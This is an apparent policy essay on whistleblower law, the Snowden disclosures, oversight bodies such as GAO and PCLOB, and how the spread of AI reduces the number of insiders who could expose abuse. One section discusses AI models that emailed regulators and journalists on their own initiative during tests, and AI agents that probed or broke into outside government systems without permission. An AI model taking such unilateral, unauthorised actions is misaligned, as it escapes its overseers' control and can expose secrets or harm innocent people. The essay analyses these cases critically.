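
Suppose an analyst discovers that her agency is unlawfully searching journalists' messages. She can report it to a manager, the agency's inspector general (an internal official who investigates misconduct), Congress or a newspaper.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants, but it leaves out the intelligence agencies. A weaker law from 1998 lets their employees and contractors take an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the person who made it can contact the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow the head's instructions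 on secure handling.

The 1998 law did not ban retaliation. A presidential directive banned it in 2012, and Congress wrote the ban into law for employees in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. An analyst who loses her job still can't take the case to court under these rules. She can complain to an inspector general and then ask a panel of three inspectors to review the result, but enforcement is up to the president.

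In 2019 a CIA officer used this route to file a complaint that Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, and the government released it about two weeks later under public pressure. The House impeached Trump, and the Senate acquitted him. The complaint reached Congress only because Atkinson was willing to work around his superiors, and Trump dismissed him for it in April 2020. Forethought wants to reform national security whistleblowing, above all so that insiders can talk to Congress.

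Leaking classified information to the press is a crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 forbids giving national defence secrets to people who are not entitled to them, and courts have not let defendants argue that the public benefited. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to five years and three months for sending a news site a single report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

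### Staff of AI companies

Engineers at an AI supplier may also learn how a government uses the company's models. The United States has no whistleblower law specifically for these engineers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects private employees only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegal acts. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers break no law. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

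Companies can also ignore a warning without punishing anyone. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

California's AI law protects some staff who report a danger, but only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. The law exempts lawful federal activity, so it offers little to an engineer who objects to a surveillance programme that government lawyers have approved. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, described in Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About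 NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, but she is mainly looking for unsafe or illegal conduct by companies.

The main US federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security flaws, breaches of federal law on AI, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill offers no reward for reporting. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court for reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

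The bill had not become law by late 2026. In June Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congressional leaders had yet to release the final defence bill in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, so the amendment might still survive. If it does not, the proposal lapses in January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as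 eager to investigate AI companies and surveillance.

Even if the Act passes, it may not help insiders much against a government. Suppose an engineer learns that an agency uses her company's model to rank protesters by influence. If the agency's lawyers have found a legal basis for this, she would have to argue that the ranking endangers public safety or national security to be protected, and a loss of political freedom does not obviously count. The Act would also protect her only from retaliation at work, not from prosecution for showing classified documents to a journalist.

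An insider's employer may not speak for her either. In November 2026, Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and work with it, when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

### European law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader than American law in several respects. It covers employees, contractors and former staff in both the public and the private sector. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach has to prove that it had another reason. People who go to the press are also protected if the authorities failed to act within the time limit, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that law.

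But the directive, which covers breaches of EU law, leaves national security and classified information to the member states. An analyst in a European spy agency therefore has to rely on her own country's rules and on the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body.

That court has protected an intelligence officer who went public. Constantin Bucur monitored telephone lines for the Romanian Intelligence Service and noticed that it was tapping journalists, politicians and businessmen without proper justification. His superiors reprimanded him for asking about it. A member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service advised him to hold a press conference, and he did so in 1996, playing some of the recordings. A Romanian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 2013 the European court ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression, partly because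 no internal channel would have worked. The ruling came almost 17 years after the press conference, so it helps officers who go public in future more than it helped him.

### What Snowden exposed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave journalists a huge collection of classified documents. The Guardian published the first story on 5 June. It reproduced a secret court order requiring part of the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Later stories described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained foreigners' messages from companies such as Google and Facebook under Section 702.

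The official overseers already knew about the call-records programme. Judges of the secret surveillance court had approved it since 2006, and the intelligence committees had received briefings. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been breaking its rules. The agency automatically checked new records against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, but only 1,935 of those numbers met the required standard of suspicion. The court restricted the programme for several months, then let it continue. The public learned of the violations only after Snowden's disclosures.

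At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, or "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but the information was classified and he did not correct Clapper in public. Congress and the court had records of the programme, but the voters who might have objected did not know about it.

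Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and superiors. The House intelligence committee found no evidence that he took them to any official responsible for handling such complaints, and the NSA released only one relevant email, which asked a question about legal authority. If he had complained formally, the 2012 ban on retaliation would not have protected him, because he was a contractor. He also knew about Thomas Drake, an NSA executive who had complained through official channels and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors brought charges against Drake that carried up to 35 years in prison, then dropped them in 2011 in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. A complaint about the call records would also have gone to the bodies that had allowed the programme to run.

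Publication gave the programme's opponents evidence they could use in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing could not prove that the government had monitored them. The American Civil Liberties Union could prove that its call records had been collected, because it was a customer of the Verizon company named in the leaked order. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in its favour, holding that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of call records. By then the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, had reached the same conclusion and had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

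Congress ended the bulk programme in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA request only those connected to particular targets. The NSA gave up this narrower programme in 2019. Also in 2015, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that had let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had started the case after reading about PRISM.

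PRISM continued under Section 702, which Congress renewed in 2018 and 2024. By the government's count, foreign targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 269,000 in 2023. Britain passed a law in 2016 that required judges to approve bulk surveillance but kept most of the powers Snowden had exposed. No American official was prosecuted over the call records, and Clapper stayed in office until 2017. The disclosures ended one programme, which had done little good, and gave others a firmer legal basis.

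Clapper called Snowden's leak the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history and said that terrorists were changing how they communicated. In 2016 the House committee concluded that most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and concerned military and intelligence work of interest to foreign enemies. Outsiders can't check how much harm followed, because the detailed assessments are secret. But the committee's point is a fair criticism of leaking in bulk, since the order to Verizon was only a few pages long and could have started the lawsuit without the rest of the collection. Clapper himself said in 2014 that the government should have told the public about the call records from the outset. Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia, which gave him citizenship in 2022.

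### Fewer insiders, fewer leaks

Snowden had seen so much partly because he had worked as a system administrator, maintaining the computers that stored the documents. In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 per cent and automate much of their work. The plan was a sensible precaution against spies, who exploit the same access. It also shows how automation reduces the number of people who could reveal an abuse, even when nobody intends to hide one.

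Suppose each insider who knows about an abuse has a 0.1 per cent chance of disclosing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* insiders discloses it that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 63 per cent with 1,000 insiders but only 2 per cent with 20. For 20 insiders to reach 63 per cent, each would have to be nearly 50 times as likely to disclose the abuse.

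Insiders do not really decide independently whether to talk, because they work under the same managers, read about the same prosecutions and pass the same loyalty checks. Suppose there is an even chance that an agency is so frightening that nobody in it will ever talk, and that otherwise each person has a 0.2 per cent chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that anyone in a group talks is lower than if each person decided independently.

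| People who know | Independent, one year | Independent, ten years | Shared fear, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 43% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 9% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 2% |

Shared fear makes a large staff a less reliable safeguard than the simple formula suggests, but it makes little difference for a small one. One person's disclosure may, however, encourage others to speak. The formula also treats every insider as equally likely to speak, but a leader who keeps only 20 people will choose the most loyal, so the true chance that one of them speaks is lower than 2 per cent.

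The figure of 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate the real rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which he wrote to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would have come out. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the NSA's surveillance, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. He worked out how likely each person was to reveal the secret in a year from the number of people he thought were involved and how long the secret lasted.

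His lowest estimate, from the NSA case, was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a secret would have a 5 per cent chance of exposure if about 2,500 people kept it for five years, or about 125 kept it for a century. A group of 1,000 would have a 0.4 per cent chance of exposure each year. The FBI case gives a rate about 60 times higher, which would raise that chance to 22 per cent. Even at the higher rate, a group of 20 would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

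These estimates are very rough. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which makes people seem more likely to talk than they are. But he also counted all of the NSA's roughly 30,000 employees as knowing its secret. If only 1,000 knew about the programmes, each was about 30 times as likely to reveal them as he calculated. Three cases are too few to show how far these errors cancel out. His assumption that conspirators act independently also fails for the reasons above. A secret that needs fewer people is easier to keep, but how much easier is far less certain.

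### Citizens who report their own state

Making each insider more willing to speak could compensate for having fewer of them. Forethought suggests that researchers at AI companies individually pledge not to work on certain uses of AI, and back their pledges with boycotts. Their employers would have to listen because researchers are expensive to replace. Forethought's model is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project helped to found in 1945. The federation supported civilian control of atomic energy.

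Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience in 1944, proposed what he called **societal verification** in a 1993 book on how to abolish nuclear weapons. Under a disarmament treaty, every state would pass laws giving its citizens the right and the duty to report their own government's breaches to an international authority. The technicians in a hidden workshop would know what they were building, even if inspectors and satellites missed it.

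But a state planning to cheat would have little interest in enforcing such a law. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave photographs and details of its secret weapons work to the Sunday Times. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 in solitary confinement. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he did not expose a breach of it, but his case shows that an insider can provide evidence of a secret weapons programme and can be severely punished for doing so.

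Recent proposals for international AI agreements have adopted the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes an article to protect people who report secret training runs, prohibited research or AI chips diverted from monitoring. It considers paying them but notes that this may look like paying citizens to defect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests guaranteeing asylum and setting up reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that such a programme could be ready in less than a year.

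That estimate seems optimistic for the reporting channels. A government that can identify a driver from a photographed number plate can also notice when one of its few AI engineers starts behaving differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes regular face-to-face contact between staff and inspectors. This has an advantage over a secret hotline because, if inspectors interview every engineer alone, the one who reports something does not stand out. The government would have to allow these interviews, though a refusal would itself be a warning to other states. The paper also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own work, so staff reports alone probably will not be enough.

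These schemes would also check only for what a treaty prohibits. If an engineer knew that her government was using a legal model against its opponents, a channel for reporting illegal training runs would not cover it.

### Should AI systems report abuse?

If AI systems do the work of 980 departed officials, they will see much of what those officials would have seen, and someone could train them to report it. But 980 copies of one model, unlike 980 people, share the same training, so if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of abuse, every copy probably will too. A government that removed the tendency to report from one copy could remove it from all of them at once.

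Some models have already reported wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a simulation in which the model, given email access and instructions to act boldly, found evidence of falsified drug-trial data and emailed regulators and journalists. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that the tendency to report wrongdoing varied widely between models. Prompts that urged a model to act morally made it report much more often, while more complex tasks and detailed procedures made it report less. An agency might therefore be able to prevent such reports by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model.

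The argument for letting AI systems report abuses is that they have no salary, pension or family to threaten, and could report an abuse as soon as it appears. But a model often sees only part of a situation. An analyst reading a senator's messages may be breaking the law, or she may be following a warrant in a file the model can't open. Like the software that screens usage logs, the model would also make many false accusations, and one sent to a newspaper could expose a real investigation or ruin an innocent person. Someone could give the model forged documents to make it accuse a rival.

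Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts in principle that an AI system might report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now it tells Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because Claude's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could be serious and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Later that year, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including US and Australian government websites in OpenAI's case, as Lau and colleagues described in September. These incidents are further reason for caution, because a model that sends classified files to outsiders on its own judgement would be hard to tell from one that has escaped control.

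Rulers might also misuse such reporting for their own ends. A model that informs its superiors of suspected misconduct would report the clerk who copies documents for a journalist at least as readily as the minister who ordered the abuse. Who receives the reports therefore matters more than how well the model detects misconduct.

A narrower arrangement avoids most of these problems. The model could refuse a clearly unlawful order and send a sealed report to one recipient named in law, such as a court or a legislative committee with security clearance. It could not contact anyone else, so a false alarm would take up some of an investigator's time but would not make a secret public. In the example of the governor and her rival's donors, the tax office's system could alert the provincial inspector when the instruction arrived, before any letters went out. The governor would then have a strong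 motive to replace the system with one that sends no reports, and a clerk who noticed the change would still need a safe place to report it.

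## What institutions do these checks need?

A clerk who wants to report the governor for targeting a rival's donors needs someone to take the complaint to. An inspector can help only if she can demand the tax office's records, does not owe her job to the governor, and understands the AI system well enough to read its logs. She must also be free to tell the assembly what she found, and able to impose a sanction or prompt someone else to impose one. An oversight body that meets only four of these five conditions can still achieve nothing.

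### Access to records

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term, and the law gives the GAO a right to agencies' records. From March 2025 to September 2026 it tried to use that right to examine the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting organisation that Donald Trump created on his first day back in office. Trump had told agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and systems.

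GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) covers six agencies. The auditors asked each one which computer systems its DOGE team could use and whether the team had followed the agency's security rules.

| Agency | Which systems the DOGE team could use | Whether it followed security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial answer | Partial answer |
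| Department of Education | Partial answer | Partial answer |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial answer | Partial answer |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial answer | No answer |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No list of systems | No answer |
| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer |

The four agencies that gave partial answers listed more than 23 systems for contracts, grants, staff records and finances. GAO could not establish whether DOGE staff were able to read personal details or change data in those systems. The evidence on security was also incomplete. The Department of Education supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth. Two agencies said they had found no security or privacy incidents, but they did not give the auditors access to the systems that track incidents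 and user activity, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Agencies Failed to Provide Full Records on DOGE System Access*.

FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* reports that three of the agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for holding back. The consumer bureau also complained of an "undue burden". The oceanic agency's lawyer said that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member (its senior member from the minority party). The Small Business Administration gave no reason.

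Some of these concerns are reasonable, since a list of who can access which system would help a hacker. But GAO has to keep such records as confidential as the agency does, and it had routinely obtained similar ones from the same agencies. The argument about ranking members is weaker still, because the law also lets GAO start an audit on its own initiative.

GAO did better where it could get evidence. It found that a DOGE team had broad access to three Treasury payment systems in early 2025, and that one team member failed to secure information properly because controls were incomplete. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no sign that DOGE staff had entered any system between 16 April and 25 July 2025. That leaves an important gap, because GAO also describes a complaint to Congress by an employee who had alleged intrusions the month before.

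An auditor has few good options when an agency refuses to hand over records. GAO can go to court, but in 2002 a federal judge threw out its suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the head of GAO had no standing to sue. The DOGE audit mostly concerned routine paperwork, such as training certificates. Logs of what intelligence officers ask an AI system are far more sensitive, so an agency could give the same reasons for withholding them and sound more convincing. This is a strong reason for an outside body to hold a copy of the usage logs from the start, so that an auditor does not have to ask the agency for them.

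### Independence from the people examined

The US president can ignore questions from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) but cannot dismiss its auditors. He has had more success against the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the bulk collection of call records. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

The board was fragile even before Trump's second term. By March 2017 only one member remained, and a promised report on the presidential order that governs much American spying abroad had never appeared, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). A president can therefore disable the board by leaving its seats empty, without firing anyone.

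On 21 January 2025 the White House emailed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused, and Trump fired them. That May a judge ruled that the firings were illegal and ordered the board to take them back (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order in July, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

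Trump won that case in June 2026. The Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and held that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise significant executive power. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* concludes that "independent agencies" are not really independent. Days after the ruling, Trump removed two members of the commission that helps states run elections. Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* reports that a White House official cited *Slaughter* and said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections.

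The privacy board's case is different because the board investigates and advises but regulates nobody. But no law expressly says that the president needs a reason to dismiss its members. In November 2026, the members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it intended to restrict dismissals when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted the clause under which members had served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

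PCLOB kept publishing after it lost its quorum. Its April staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), supported the surveillance powers under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The report lists a single board member, Beth Williams, who served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. Senator Ron Wyden told people not to "fall for it". A spokesperson answered that the board had adopted rules for staff reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

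Williams's background does not make the report wrong, and earlier members from both parties also found Section 702 valuable. But in 2023 the board's three Democrats wanted to require the surveillance court's approval for searches for Americans' messages, and Williams was one of two members who dissented. With only one member, the board can no longer show readers where informed people disagree.

Britain's **Investigatory Powers Commissioner** is harder to remove. The commissioner must be a current or former senior judge, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can end the appointment early, except on a few grounds such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. After a minister signs a surveillance warrant, one of the commissioner's judges must approve it before it takes effect. In an emergency the surveillance can begin at once, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days.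 Intelligence agency staff must by law give the commissioner whatever the office needs.

Even so, the commissioner depended on MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, to report its own failures. MI5 had been keeping some intercepted data without proper safeguards since at least 2014. It told the commissioner in February 2019, although senior staff had known well before. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law and that ministers had unlawfully approved warrants without making adequate enquiries, but the tribunal did not cancel the warrants. The commissioner also has some reason not to be too troublesome, because each term lasts only three years and the prime minister decides whether to renew it.

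### Skill, staff and comparable tools

In October 2026, GAO published a review of how the US Department of Defense applies its own rules for responsible AI. The department cooperated, so access was less of a problem than with DOGE. GAO surveyed officials in charge of ten projects, out of more than 300, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives their answers:

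- Six had identified risks in using their systems in real operations.
- Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use.

Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten selected projects cannot represent 300. The answers came from the people building the systems, who may well have judged their own projects more kindly than an outside tester would have. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which carries less force than a formal department instruction.

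The division that promotes these principles had only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. The staff's job is to guide and train others, not to inspect every project, but even that is a lot for three people. If they had to look at all 300 projects, they could spend about two days on each in a 220-day working year. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

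An outside inspector would have to examine millions of sessions. More staff would not be enough, and she would need AI roughly as good as the agency's to screen them. If that AI comes from the same supplier, it may miss the same things as the system she is inspecting. She would also need people who can tell when the software is wrong, and they could earn much more at an AI company. Britain has partly addressed this problem by giving the commissioner a statutory panel of technical experts, who advise on changes in technology and on ways to make surveillance less intrusive.

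### Freedom to publish

An inspector with good evidence may still be unable to share it with anyone who could act on it. In 2009 the US Senate's intelligence committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. Its staff read the documents in a CIA building, on computers the CIA had provided. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and the CIA's director apologised. That December, after months of argument over what to black out, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full report, more than 6,700 pages long, is still classified.

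A government can also delay a report until it matters less. The British Parliament's intelligence committee finished a report on Russian interference in March 2019 and sent it to the prime minister in October for clearance. He did not clear it before the general election in December, and it came out in July 2020.

Governments need to keep some secrets, since a committee that published a spy's name could get the spy killed. But the agency under investigation usually has the first say on what is too dangerous to publish. An outside judge could decide instead, by a deadline. Alternatively, the overseer could publish only its finding, such as "the agency broke rule 4 on 300 occasions", and keep the details secret.

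### Power to impose or trigger a sanction

Brazil provides the best evidence on what happens when all the earlier conditions hold and voters or courts can punish officials. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors visited each town, and the government posted their findings online and sent them to prosecutors and the press. The lottery let a small staff put thousands of mayors at risk of an audit, and it prevented the government from auditing only its opponents.

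Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used this lottery in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). They studied 373 towns whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004. The government released the audit before the vote in 205 of them and after it in the other 168. Because chance had decided the order, the researchers could compare mayors whose voters had the findings with equally corrupt mayors whose voters did not.

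Voters used the audit findings, but they needed someone to broadcast them. Where auditors had found two corrupt violations, releasing the report before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points, or 17 per cent. In towns with a local radio station, the drop was about 11 points. A clean audit in a town with local radio raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 17 points. Averaged over all mayors, the audits had no clear effect because the gains and losses partly cancelled out.

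*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), by Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan, compares towns that the lottery had picked for a second audit with towns facing their first. The previously audited towns had 8 per cent less corruption. An earlier audit also made legal action against corruption, such as a conviction or a police raid, about 20 per cent more likely. In the researchers' model, most of the reduction in corruption comes from mayors' fear of legal and other penalties, and a smaller part comes from elections.

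An 8 per cent reduction is modest for a programme with such favourable conditions. The threat of an audit cut theft by about 30 per cent in Olken's Javanese villages, though he measured missing spending on one project and the Brazilian study measured irregularities that auditors found years later. The Brazilian results also depended on federal auditors, police and judges whom the mayors did not control. A president who misuses AI has no level of government above him, so the evidence applies better to a provincial governor.

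An audit with no sanction behind it may change very little. After examining DOGE's access to the payment systems, GAO made six recommendations to the Treasury in April 2026. By September the Treasury had not carried out any of them.

The political scientist Jonathan Fox reached a similar conclusion about citizens in *Social Accountability* (2015), a review of existing evaluations. Programmes that only gave people information had mixed results, while those that also helped them organise and strengthened the government's ability to respond looked more promising. Fox sums this up as "voice" needing "teeth". He sorted the programmes after their results were known, which makes it easier to find a pattern, but the later trial in Uganda fits it, since clinics improved more where health officials had attended the meetings.

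A website for complaints about a state's AI would probably do little alone. If 400 people complain about their tax letters, somebody has to be able to suspend the cases, open the system's log and discipline whoever gave the system its instructions.

### The Church Committee

The US Senate came closest to meeting all five conditions in 1975, when it set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The New York Times had just reported that the CIA was spying on Americans at home, and trust in the presidency was low after Watergate. The committee's staff of about 150 obtained secret files and questioned hundreds of people. The committee published its findings on plots to assassinate foreign leaders even though President Gerald Ford had asked it not to.

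The final reports, from 1976, described decades of abuse. The National Security Agency had obtained millions of private telegrams from telegraph companies. The CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. The tax service had kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and begun some tax investigations for political reasons. Government agencies have therefore run schemes like the governor's before, but they needed many more staff to do it.

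The committee could prove so much because the agencies had documented much of what they did. Few individuals were punished. Two senior FBI officials were convicted in 1980 of authorising illegal break-ins, but President Reagan pardoned them the next year. The lasting results were new institutions: permanent intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress, and a secret court, set up by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, to approve the surveillance of suspected spies inside the United States.

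Congress intended the court to stop presidents from ordering such wiretaps on their own authority. After September 2001, however, President George W. Bush authorised wiretapping inside the United States without going to the court, and in 2006 his Justice Department argued that the Constitution gave him the power to do so. The court also has serious limits when the government does use it:

- **It normally hears only the government.** A 2015 law lets it appoint outside experts to argue the other side in important cases, though targets still do not know that there is a case.
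- **It rarely refuses.** From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. This makes it look more docile than it is, since the government changed about a quarter of its applications in response to the court's questions during three months of 2013.
- **It relies on what officials tell it.** In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges had approved all four applications.
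- **Its orders are classified.** The public knows that it approved a certification under Section 702 in March 2026, before that section's repeal, because lawmakers and congressional aides said so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was created as a remedy for secret abuse, but it later approved the secret collection of call records that Snowden exposed. A court overseeing government AI would have the same problems unless its judges could inspect the system's logs themselves and hear from a lawyer whose job is to argue against the government.

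### Designing for the worst official

Andrew Ferguson, an American law professor, thinks rules for police technology should assume that someone will abuse it. *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2021) describes three other attitudes. Some people trust the police to manage new tools themselves, which is how most American police technology has spread. Others see every new tool as a threat to the less powerful and want a ban. Reformers in between rely on policies, audits and technical rules. Ferguson finds all three inadequate and proposes a **tyrant test** to identify which limits would still hold if a tyrant ran the system.

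Ferguson's model is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches. Its drafters feared a powerful central government, so they let it search people's homes only under checks that others controlled. Ferguson wants legislatures, courts and local communities to have real authority over surveillance, and individuals to have enforceable rights. Several bodies should have overlapping oversight, so that a failure in one does not disable the rest.

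For the governor's tax office, the test might require the assembly to approve the AI system before the office buys it. A judge would have to approve any instruction that singles out a group of people, and the office could not hold lists of political donors. Each taxpayer could sue and obtain the log entry for her letter. An honest governor would find most of these rules unnecessary, but they are meant to constrain a successor who may not be honest.

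Some critics argue that heavy oversight weakens security. Before the September 2001 attacks, rules separated the FBI's intelligence work from its criminal investigations, partly to stop officers from using the surveillance court to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. That August, the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, was in the United States. A headquarters analyst told a criminal investigator that he could not join the search, and Mihdhar later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The official commission on the attacks found that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. But rules that busy staff are likely to misunderstand can be as harmful as rules that are too strict, and several overlapping oversight bodies would probably produce more such rules.

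Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a related argument in January 2026, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". If a rival gains a decisive lead while an oversight committee is still waiting to meet, good oversight will do little to make up for it.

GAO's Pentagon review gives some reason to doubt that the choice is so stark. While the coordinating council was not meeting, four parts of the department struggled to put AI into use and thought that working together would have helped. GAO argues that responsible practices speed up adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. We would expect an audit office to hold this view, and complaints from four parts of the department are weak evidence about the whole. The view is still plausible, because an army that does not know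 when its targeting software fails will use it badly.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the checks depend on how much harm a delay would do. A missile-defence system must act before a judge could approve it, but it can keep a log for a judge to review later. Britain's emergency warrants follow the same principle. A program that ranks citizens by their political opinions can wait for a judge, and a government that claims otherwise should have to explain why the program is urgent.

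### What a new Congress could change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Until then, members such as Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia can only ask the White House how it keeps records of Trump's conversations with a chatbot. The oceanic agency's objection to audits requested by ranking members will lose most of its force once Democrats chair the committees.

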